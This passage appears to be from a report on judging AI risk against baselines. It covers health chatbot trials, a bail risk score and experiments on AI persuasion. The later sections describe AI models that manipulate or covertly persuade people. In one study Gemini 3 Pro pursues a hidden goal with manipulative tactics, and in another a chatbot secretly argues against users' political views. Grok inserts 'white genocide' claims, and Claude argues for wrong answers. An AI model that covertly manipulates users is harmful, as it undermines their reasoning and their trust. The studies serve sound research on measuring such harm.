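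The best evidence on real medical decisions comes from a large public hospital in China. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered some patients a chatbot before they saw the doctor, in an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits. The chatbot nearly always added warnings when it discussed antibiotics or traditional Chinese medicines, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time.

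Patients' treatment changed in the same direction. Among patients of the same doctors, offering the chatbot reduced the share who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share who had diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, so the estimated effects on those who did are about six times as large. Lower spending on medicines offset higher spending on tests and left total spending unchanged, so a developer who looked only at the total would have concluded that the chatbot made no difference.

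It is unclear whether patients were better off. Doctors there prescribe too many antibiotics, but some of the prescriptions they didn't write may have been for medicines that patients needed. Patients offered the chatbot were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks. That result was marginally significant, and since these patients were also less satisfied, some may have gone elsewhere for care. Patients in the control group could presumably still use other chatbots, so the experiment measures the effect of offering this one to people who already had alternatives.

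### Clinicians in Kenya

Professionals can catch an AI's errors more easily than patients can, though they may also ignore good advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant based on GPT-4o in 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, see most patients there. The assistant read an officer's notes during the consultation and showed a green, yellow or red signal along with its advice.

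The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers, rather than individual patients, to work with or without the AI assistant, because an officer who learned something from the AI with one patient could apply it to the next. The 51 officers without the assistant used their usual sources of information. Between April and July 2025, the trial enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Doctors who did not know which officers had the AI judged each case.

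Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI arm (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control arm (2.0%), a raw difference of 1.5 more failures per 1,000 with AI. But the arms had different mixes of clinics. At one clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 of the 1,489 patients, and at another only 90 of 675. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), and the estimated effect of AI was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 (interval from 13 fewer to 1 more).

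That upper limit would meet a margin of 2 extra failures per 1,000. However, the researchers had set no margin in advance, and they warn against treating the absence of a difference as proof of equal safety. They also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI arm and 29 in the control arm. If a third of the 32 additional missing patients had suffered a treatment failure, the AI arm's failure rate would rise by about 2 per 1,000. The trial provides even weaker evidence about the worst outcomes. There were 14 deaths or hospitalizations in the AI arm and 17 in the control arm, and detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

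The AI improved the officers' notes. With it, the odds that expert reviewers found the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The reviewers also assessed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red signal and considered 918 safe and appropriate, or mostly so. But grading the advice alone would not have shown that officers followed it fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, or that the reviewers judged their choice justified in only 284.

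### Judges and a score for bail decisions

Researchers cannot always tell whether a decision was correct. When a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, demands cash bail from someone who has been arrested, nobody learns how that person would have behaved if released without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to compare decisions despite this gap and applies it to a risk score that a fixed formula calculates from a person's age and criminal history.

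1. Chance determines, case by case, whether the judge sees the score's recommendation.
2. The researchers judge each decision by what would happen if the person were released without bail. The judge can wrongly release someone who goes on to commit a new crime, or wrongly demand cash from someone who would not have.
3. They count wrongful releases directly, since they can observe what released people do.
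4. They work out the change in unnecessary cash bail from the change in successful releases.

The last step works because random assignment makes the two groups of cases alike. Suppose 750 of every 1,000 people in each group would commit no crime if released. Without the score, the judge releases 600 of them and demands cash from the other 150. With the score, the judge releases 580 and demands cash from 170. The researchers can see the 600 and the 580, so they know the score led to 20 more unnecessary demands for cash, even though they never learn the 750, the 150 or the 170.

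They then combine the two errors:

R = share wrongly released + ℓ × share unnecessarily given cash bail,

where ℓ is how bad unnecessary bail is relative to a wrongful release. They can calculate the difference in R between the judge with the score and the judge alone, though not R itself for either one.

No cases were decided by the score alone, but the researchers could calculate its recommendation for every case. If the score recommended cash bail and the judge released the person without it, the person's later behaviour shows whether the score was wrong. If the score recommended release and the judge demanded cash bail, nobody knows whether the score was wrong, so the researchers consider the best and worst possibilities. This gives a range for the difference between the score and the judge, and the range tends to be narrower when the two agree more often.

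In 1,891 cases, seeing the score did not significantly change the judge's overall error rate or the rate of either kind of error. Following the score alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions. The judge alone was clearly preferable to the score alone if unnecessary bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrongful release. Below that ratio, the comparison was inconclusive. These results come from interim data, and the method considers only what people would do without cash bail, not whether bail would have prevented a crime.

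The method requires that the recommendation affect the outcome only through the decision, so the arrested person must not know whether the judge saw it. This is harder to ensure with a chatbot, because the person who reads the advice is also the one it affects. The woman with the tight chest might stay at home in either arm but take an aspirin only because the chatbot suggested it.

### How equal accuracy can hide different errors

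Suppose that 1,000 people have chest pain and 100 of them need hospital care. In a trial, they make these mistakes:

| | Missed emergencies | Needless visits |
|---|---|---|
| With a search engine | 20 | 100 |
| With a chatbot | 50 | 70 |

Both groups make 120 mistakes, so both are 88% accurate. But 30 more people with emergencies stay at home in the chatbot group. If a missed emergency does as much harm as 20 needless visits, the chatbot group suffers more than twice as much harm (1,070 units against 500). A developer should therefore set a separate margin for missed emergencies that applies however many needless visits the chatbot prevents.

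Two sources of advice can also miss the same number of emergencies but harm different people. In the tests of ChatGPT Health, the model recognized every stroke but usually underestimated the asthma attack. If people using a search engine miss strokes more often and asthma attacks less often, switching to the chatbot could shift harm to people with asthma without changing the total number of missed emergencies. The chatbot could also repeat its error for many users at once. Reporting results separately for each type of emergency would reveal the shift.

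The bail trial contains a real example, visible in counts from a 2024 preprint of the paper:

| Cases in which the judge demanded cash | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Score recommended release | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Score recommended cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |

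The judge demanded cash about equally often with and without the recommendation, but with it, the judge demanded cash more often from people with high risk scores and less often from everyone else. This might have been an improvement if the score had accurately predicted who would commit a crime, but the judge's accuracy did not detectably improve. Some people probably had to pay because of the score, and others probably avoided paying.

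### Comparing systems when the right answer is unknown

Organizations often replace a process without knowing how many of its decisions were right. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, propose a framework for estimating the marginal risk of such a change. An evaluator compares the AI with the existing process on one or more of three kinds of measure:

- predictability, such as whether a system gives the same answer when someone rephrases the question;
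- capability, such as benchmark scores, speed and agreement with human reviewers;
- interaction dominance, which means success in games where, for example, each system tries to change the other's mind.

One system beats another only if it is at least as good on every chosen measure and better on at least one. If neither beats the other, the evaluator calls them incomparable and says what further evidence could show which is better.

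These measures are weak evidence about harm. A chatbot that told everyone with chest pain to stay at home would be harmful even though it was perfectly predictable. Agreement with human reviewers falls when an AI makes new mistakes, but also when it corrects the reviewers' mistakes. Chen, Ma and colleagues say that greater capability can mean greater potential for harm, yet they count higher performance in a system's favour when they combine the results. There is also no obvious reason why a system that wins arguments would give safer advice.

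Chen, Ma and colleagues present a case study of an organization that has two people score each application and calls in a third if the scores differ too much. They tried replacing one of the two with a language model. The model agreed with human reviewers less than the humans agreed with each other, but the paper gives no figures. The study covers only the first two of the framework's four phases and stops before the step that decides which system is better. It also assumes that the existing process has a tolerable level of risk and that the AI brings no new kind of risk large enough to overwhelm the safeguards. A safety case would need evidence for both assumptions.

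The Wisconsin trial estimated the difference between two ways of making bail decisions without knowing the truth about each case, even though Chen, Ma and colleagues give bail as an example of a decision for which the truth is unknowable. An organization that can randomize and observe some outcomes should therefore do so before relying on MARIA.

The framework is more useful for deciding which cases experts should check, namely critical ones in which the systems disagree. For a yes-or-no decision, checking the disagreements is enough to measure the difference in errors, because two systems that give the same answer are either both right or both wrong. Suppose a chatbot and a nurse line give different advice on 80 of 1,000 written cases. Doctors need to review only those 80. If they side with the nurses on 50 and the chatbot on 30, the chatbot makes 20 more errors per 1,000 cases. The doctors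 should also record which errors are missed emergencies. The developer would still need a trial to learn what people do with the advice.

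## Persuasion: what to compare an AI's influence with

When a chatbot and a nurse line give different advice about chest pain, a doctor can usually tell which is wrong. There is no similar way to settle whether a voter should support a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. If a chatbot persuades someone to support it, researchers can measure how far that person's opinion moved, but they have no correct answer to compare the new opinion with.

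Some researchers avoid this problem by asking only about facts. Others tell an AI which side to argue and measure how far people move toward it, which shows influence but not harm. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind also judge the method of persuasion. They regard manipulation as harmful in itself because it undermines a person's ability to reason, so they counted an AI's manipulative tactics as well as measuring changes in belief and behaviour. The number of tactics did not consistently predict the AI's influence. A developer who finds few such tactics in a chatbot's transcripts therefore can't conclude that the chatbot changes few minds.

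Persuasion also lacks a neutral source to use as a baseline. In the British experiment by Luettgau and colleagues, researching a topic made people agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, by 0.23 on the study's scale. The shift was about the same with a chatbot as with a search engine (difference 0.02, 95% interval −0.12 to 0.16). The chatbots therefore had no detectable political influence compared with search, but they seem to have moved people to the left compared with doing no research. The experiment can't show whether the sources were slanted or the facts happened to favour that side.

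A further difficulty is that one operator can push many people the same way. Friends, newspapers and web pages pull people in different directions, so much of their influence cancels out across a population. A company can use a single instruction to change what its chatbot tells millions of people. If this moved one voter in a hundred from the leading candidate to the runner-up, hardly anyone would notice a change in the people around them, but it would reverse the result of an election otherwise won by less than two percentage points.

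Studies of AI persuasion have used five main comparators, and each measures something different:

| Comparator | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| An unrelated conversation | The whole effect of being exposed to the AI's arguments |
| A static message | What a conversation adds to reading one side of the case |
| A search engine | The effect of asking an AI instead of looking things up |
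| A human persuader | The effect of replacing a person who argues for the same side |
| An unmodified chatbot | The effect of instructing or training a chatbot to persuade |

### An unrelated conversation

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to get people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

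A persuasive conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave the organization behind the petition an average of 8 pence more.

The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. This is weak evidence that they are unrelated, because with 15 data points the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The second experiment's direct comparison of eight strategies is more convincing. Telling the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

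An exploratory analysis suggests why. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A developer who measured only opinions could miss people a chatbot had persuaded to act on a view they already held.

An unrelated conversation is also a suitable comparison only if nobody else would have asked these people to sign. Without AI, the charities might have sent emails or volunteers. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed earlier petition experiments and concluded that the AI's effects were comparable to those of canvassing and direct messages, and in many cases larger. But those experiments varied considerably, so the review is a poor substitute for a control group that meets a canvasser.

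### A static message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had already compared conversations with written messages. In its three experiments, 19 models argued about 707 political issues with a total of 76,977 UK adults. Most of the results compare people who had a persuasive conversation with people who did not. In two of the experiments, some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message that an AI had written.

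A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further than its message did, on a 100-point scale, which made it 41% more persuasive. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. These figures imply the following total shifts:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift after reading the message | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Shift after the conversation | 10.1 | 10.5 |
| Added by the conversation | 2.9 | 3.6 |

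A developer could truthfully say that a GPT-4.5 conversation moves opinions by 10.5 points, or that it adds 3.6 points over a written message. The smaller figure suits a campaign that would otherwise have sent people a leaflet. However, an AI also wrote the message, so even this comparison does not show what would happen without AI.

A model's influence can also change with an update. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which is about the same as the difference in persuasiveness between a conversation and a message.

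Others can also train a model to persuade. When the researchers generated at least twelve possible replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the most persuasive, the persuasive effect of a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so researchers have some evidence of harm even on questions of opinion.

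Google DeepMind's test also compared the AI with static text. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India to consider questions of public policy, finance or health. Some participants discussed the questions with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one option. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone. The control group read information cards instead.

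The cards also favoured one option, so the experiment measures what the AI adds to one-sided reading. If the cards moved people by 8 points and Gemini moved them by 11, the measured effect would be 3 points. This understates the AI's influence on anyone who would otherwise have read a balanced article or nothing. The results also varied between countries and subjects. Google DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), reports that the AI was least effective on health, where the researchers tried to change which dietary supplements people preferred. A developer should be cautious about using that result to reassure people about financial advice.

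### A search engine

In their main test, Luettgau and colleagues found that research with a chatbot improved political knowledge about as much as research with a search engine. They had decided in advance to treat differences within ±0.05 as negligible, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.09 to 0.13. They present the result as further support for there being no difference. The test did not detect one, but it also did not show that AI and search were equivalent, because that would require the whole interval to fall within ±0.05.

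Separate trials with 1,711 people compared ordinary GPT-4o with versions instructed to persuade people or flatter their existing beliefs. Again, there was no detectable difference in how well people told true statements from false ones (0.03, interval −0.06 to 0.12). This offers limited reassurance, because the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side and could have moved people toward true claims in some conversations and false ones in others without changing the average.

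### Human persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by reporting results for true and false answers separately. In its experiment, participants earned money for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant paid for each success. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

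| Share of answers that were correct | Alone | With a paid human | With Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

Claude raised accuracy more than the human persuaders did when it argued for the right answer, and lowered it more when it argued for the wrong one. Averaging the two rows would have made the human persuaders appear to have no effect, at 70.2%, and Claude almost none, at 68.8%. On these figures, Claude would lower accuracy relative to working alone if it argued for the wrong answer more than about 45% of the time.

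The choice of comparator matters a lot here too. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people were 15.1 points less accurate than those working alone, but only 7.3 points less accurate than those with a human persuader. The smaller figure applies when an operator would otherwise have hired people to mislead the same audience. Most people who ask a chatbot a question would not otherwise have dealt with someone paid to mislead them, so the larger figure is a better guide to how much it would harm them.

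The human persuaders were ordinary online workers whose messages averaged 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. A professional salesperson would be a tougher comparison. The quiz takers also knew that their partner might be unhelpful, and they learned from experience. Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question. People who trust their usual chatbot may be less suspicious at the start.

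In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive than the humans overall, but it was better at getting people to choose wrong answers. The human figures came from the first experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to face a human or DeepSeek.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders, including an earlier version of this study. The seven studies had 17,422 participants and yielded 12 estimates. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations (Hedges' g), with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093.

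That interval rules out a large average advantage for either side, but it is a poor guide to any particular chatbot. About 76% of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Some studies used GPT-3 to write a single message, others had Claude 3.7 hold a conversation, and two estimates came from asking people how effective a message seemed. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so none of the models is recent. Hölbling and colleagues found that the model, the subject and the format together explained most of the variation, but they warn that 12 estimates are too few for this analysis.

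A developer who relied on the average would also need to consider the number of conversations. An AI exactly as persuasive as a human adds no influence in a conversation where it replaces a human. But an operator who could afford a thousand conversations conducted by humans may be able to afford a million conducted by AI, and in most of those the AI would not be replacing anyone.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

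In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users quickly noticed. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much a more careful operator could persuade users.

They built a chatbot platform that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People used it for four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for eight weeks, from August to September 2026:

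- The stealth group's chatbot had instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.
- The control group had the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The third group also had the unmodified chatbot, but at the end each person had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view of basic income.

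The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it relates to everyday topics such as jobs and money. They paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction (interval roughly zero to 0.069), or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations (interval 0.305 to 0.412), about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated one of their questions as a hypothetical referendum on a $1,500 monthly payment. Stealth persuasion changed the vote by 1 percentage point, which chance could explain, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

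The tenfold gap overstates the difference in lasting influence because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterward. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In a side experiment on social media, Velez and colleagues found that 60% remained after three weeks. If the open conversation's effect faded at similar rates, it would fall to between 0.13 and 0.22, about four to six times the stealth effect.

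### Exposure times effect

A persuasive chatbot can influence only people who encounter its arguments. The average effect on a population is therefore roughly

share of people exposed × average effect on those exposed.

Most persuasion experiments pay everyone to have the conversation, which sets the first term to 100%. In the stealth group, 60% of people ever had a conversation in which basic income came up, and it came up in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had had such a conversation, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. They estimate that reaching 60% would otherwise have taken 11 more weeks.

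Some people in the other groups also discussed basic income with their chatbots. Among people who completed the final survey, being in the stealth group raised the share who ever heard the chatbot argue the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected people only through such conversations, the effect on those who heard the argument because of them was

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

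standard deviations. The exact published figure is 0.068. Limited exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap. The remaining factor of about five comes from a weaker effect on those who were exposed, partly because of fading and partly because the argument was so brief. The sentences about basic income in a stealth conversation typically came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one.

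The side experiment helps separate the effects of brevity and subtlety. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented it either favourably or with a balance of pros and cons. Exposure was nearly guaranteed, and the whole conversation was about social media.

| Comparison | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Stealth instructions against none, everyone assigned | 0.034 |
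| The same, only people who heard the argument because of the instructions | 0.068 |
| Favourable against balanced chatbot, in a conversation about social media | 0.168 |
| Open persuasion about basic income against an unrelated conversation | 0.36 |

The subjects differ, so the third row is only a rough guide to what would happen with basic income. It suggests that a one-sided chatbot could have considerable influence once people start discussing the subject at length.

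Hearing the argument more often did not seem to increase its effect on attitudes. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how often basic income would come up. The third of people with the highest predictions heard the argument 1.87 times on average, compared with 0.78 times for the lowest third, but the effect was about the same in both groups.

An operator could try having the chatbot argue more forcefully, but users might notice. Even with these restrained instructions, participants in the stealth group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or continue using it. They did not use it detectably less during the experiment, but the researchers were paying them.

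A small effect on many people can outweigh a large effect on a few. Suppose 10 million voters use a chatbot. If 1% of them have an open conversation that changes the vote among them by 21 points, the outcome shifts by 21,000 votes. If stealth persuasion changes the vote by 1 point among all 10 million, the outcome shifts by 100,000 votes. The interval around that 1 point runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true shift could be zero or 370,000 votes. A developer would need a much more precise estimate to claim that stealth persuasion adds little risk to a close election.

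### What an unmodified chatbot leaves out as a baseline

Because both groups in the eight-week experiment used a chatbot, the 0.034 measures the effect of a secret instruction. The effect of using a persuasive chatbot instead of none has two parts:

(stealth − none) = (stealth − unmodified) + (unmodified − none).

The experiment estimates only the influence that the hidden instruction adds. If the unmodified chatbot had also made people more favourable to basic income, for example by describing it sympathetically whenever they asked about unemployment, that influence would have affected every group, so the comparison would not have shown it. The result can therefore support a claim that a hidden instruction would add little influence, but not a claim that ordinary chatbots have little. Measuring the unmodified chatbot's influence would require a group that used no AI, which is a pre-AI baseline.

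The experiment also provides little evidence about topics that users raise themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote may get a long, detailed answer about the decision they are about to make, which is closer to the open conversation than to a passing remark about basic income. Such questions are rare. About 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

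Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 4.3 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9%. The definition was broad enough to include help with an official form. Most requests were practical, and people asked for information or help with a text far more often than they stated an opinion. The collections do not represent AI users in general, since they include conversations from a site for comparing models and conversations that users chose to share.

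For a claim about votes, the share of people who discuss an election with an AI is more useful than the share of conversations about it, which can make exposure look smaller than it is. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 80 in eight weeks. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of being about an election, about a third of such users would have at least one. The true share is probably lower, because the same politically interested people tend to ask repeatedly. Luettgau and colleagues estimated that up to 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot to look for information relevant to their choice around the 2024 election.

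The stealth chatbot also argued against everyone's existing view, telling supporters of basic income about its drawbacks and opponents about its benefits. A real operator would more likely push everybody in one direction. The effect was 0.057 among opponents and 0.022 among supporters. The experiment has no estimate of the effect of encouraging people in what they already believe, though the petition experiments suggest that these people may be the easiest to move to action.

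### Which effect a randomized conversation identifies

When researchers randomly assign people to a persuasive chatbot, they control its instructions but not the conversation. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, illustrate this with a hypothetical experiment in which one group talks to a rude chatbot. A therapist in that group calms the chatbot down and has a fairly polite conversation. An internet troll in the same group insults it at once and gets insulted back. Their personalities shape the conversations they have, and may also affect the attitudes the researchers want to explain.

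Let Z be the chatbot that a person is assigned, C the conversation that results, and Y the person's attitude afterward. Randomization identifies the assignment effect,

E[Y(z) − Y(z′)],

which is the average difference between assigning people to chatbot z and to chatbot z′. It does not by itself identify E[Y(c) − Y(c′)], the effect of having one conversation instead of another. Nor does it identify the effect of a single feature, such as rudeness, because the conversations also differ in other ways.

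For a claim about marginal risk, the assignment effect is usually the right one, because a developer decides which chatbot to release, not which conversations people will have with it. This effect is the difference made by giving people access to one system instead of another, and it depends on who the users are. If therapists took part in the trial and trolls use the product, the same chatbot will produce different conversations and possibly different effects.

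In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasion strategies and found that each additional factual claim in the AI's messages was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. They had randomly assigned the strategies but not the number of claims, and a strategy that adds facts may also change the tone or length of the messages. So we can conclude from the experiments that the information strategy persuades, but not that removing ten claims would reduce the effect by 3 points. A developer who wants to make a chatbot safer by removing claims should test the modified chatbot against the original.

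In the eight-week experiment, people who heard the stealth chatbot's argument were presumably more likely to talk about jobs and the economy than people who did not, so the researchers divided the assignment effect by the increase in exposure instead of comparing these two groups directly.

### How safety policies treat manipulation

OpenAI used to assess persuasion before releasing a model. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*, although recent models had reached "medium" risk, according to *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (Axios, 2025). *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company intended to rely on rules against using its models for political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations after release.

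Experts disagreed about the decision. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that detects manipulated media, called it a mistake because language models were becoming so persuasive. An AI safety researcher who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously thought it reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even on the company's list of risks for further research.

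OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* covers manipulation again, including election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. The framework sets risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control but not for manipulation, and it gives no baseline like the 2021 date it uses for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better safeguard than testing beforehand.

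Monitoring can catch a customer who uses a model to run thousands of fake accounts, but measuring how many opinions those accounts changed requires a comparison. Monitoring is also an awkward safeguard against the danger in the eight-week experiment, because the company running the chatbot would be giving the instructions. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could audit chatbots by sending them the same questions over time and checking whether the answers become more political.

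Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) does name a baseline. A model reaches the framework's manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that it would reasonably cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a baseline without generative AI. The company describes this threshold, too, as exploratory.

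The comparison changes when Google DeepMind decides whether it may release a model that has reached the threshold. It can then take account of other public models. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it considers the marginal risk of its own release likely to be low. As with health advice, this reasoning is weaker for manipulation than for weapons, because people who already use Gemini would not be exposed to manipulation by a competitor's model just because that model was available.

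The company's experiments also only partly match its baseline of a world without generative AI. The information cards involve no conversation with an AI, but in that world not everyone would read one-sided cards, and many people would never think about the subject. To estimate the additional harm, the company would need a control group that used its usual sources of information, and data on how often the subject comes up when people aren't paid to discuss it.

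## When the AI does not simply replace another source of advice

A developer who says "people would only have looked it up anyway" is relying on the substitution assumption, which is that the AI only takes the place of another source that would have led to similar decisions. For each consultation, this amounts to three claims:

1. Without the AI, the person would have taken the same question to another source.
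2. The person uses the AI instead of that source and not in addition to it.
3. The resulting decision is about as likely to cause harm as the one the other source would have led to.

If all three are true of nearly everyone, the marginal risk is close to zero. Let R_k(AI) be the risk with the AI among people who would otherwise have used alternative k. With the shares s_k and risks R(k) from the earlier formula,

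marginal risk = Σ s_k × [R_k(AI) − R(k)],

and the assumption makes every bracket small. A small total does not show that the assumption holds, because large brackets can offset each other. The formula also has two limits of its own. It considers only average harm, and it treats R(k) as fixed even if people stop using source k.

### People who would have asked nobody

In the original example, the invented health chatbot prevented 2.2 harmful outcomes per 1,000 consultations. That example left out people who would have gone to a doctor or hospital without first asking anyone for advice. Suppose they make up 30% of users and 2 per 1,000 of them would have come to harm.

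| Without the chatbot, users would have | Share | Harm per 1,000 without it | Harm per 1,000 with it | Contribution to marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gone straight to care | 30% | 2 | 12 | +3.0 |
| Had no help | 20% | 20 | 12 | −1.6 |
| Used a search engine | 35% | 14 | 12 | −0.7 |
| Called a nurse line | 15% | 6 | 12 | +0.9 |
| All users | 100% | 10.4 | 12 | +1.6 |

The baseline falls from 14.2 to 10.4 harmful outcomes per 1,000, so the same chatbot now adds 1.6, mainly because it gives people who were about to get care a reason to wait. If the other three alternatives stay in the same proportions, the chatbot starts to add harm once about one user in six would have gone straight to care.

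A survey can easily miss people who would have gone straight to hospital if it asks only which other source of advice they would have consulted, because they have no answer to tick. The remaining 70% of users have a baseline of 14 harmful outcomes per 1,000. Using that baseline, the developer would report that the chatbot prevents 2 harmful outcomes per 1,000 when it actually adds 1.6.

Many people consult a chatbot before deciding whether to get care. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults. In the survey, 34% used chatbots for at least one health reason, and 15% (about 44% of those health users) used them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. In a KFF (2026) poll, 41% of people who had used AI for health information said a major reason was wanting to look something up before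 deciding whether to see a provider.

Most of them seem to get care anyway. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that 84% of recent users still saw a provider. The share who skipped a visit because of the AI, the 14% mentioned earlier, is the best direct estimate of how often it displaces care. KFF's figures suggest that young people are less likely to get care after asking AI. Among adults under 30, 36% had asked AI about their physical health in the past year, and 21% had asked and then not followed up with a doctor, nearly six in ten of those who asked. But some of those who didn't follow up would never have gone to a doctor, and others had nothing that needed one.

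In the Chinese hospital experiment, Chen and colleagues found that offering patients a chatbot did not materially change whether they kept their appointments. This is mildly reassuring, but those patients had already booked, and the people most at risk of being talked out of care may be those still deciding whether to seek it. Tanatarova (2026) reports in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* that a Florida man who had suffered a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment. If that is true, and he would otherwise have sought treatment promptly, his case belongs in the first row of the table.

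The alternatives to AI advice also depend on the time of day. Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations with Microsoft's chatbot in *How people use Copilot for Health* (2026) and found that questions about personal symptoms and emotional health became more common in the evening and at night. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. Most of that share would be expected even if people asked at a constant rate while awake, because if clinics close at weekends, about 60% of the waking hours of someone who sleeps eight hours a night fall outside those times.

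At 2 a.m., a user's realistic alternatives to the AI may be an emergency department, a web page or going back to bed, which have rates of 2, 14 and 20 in the invented example. An analyst who applies a daytime mix of alternatives to night-time users could overestimate or underestimate the baseline rate.

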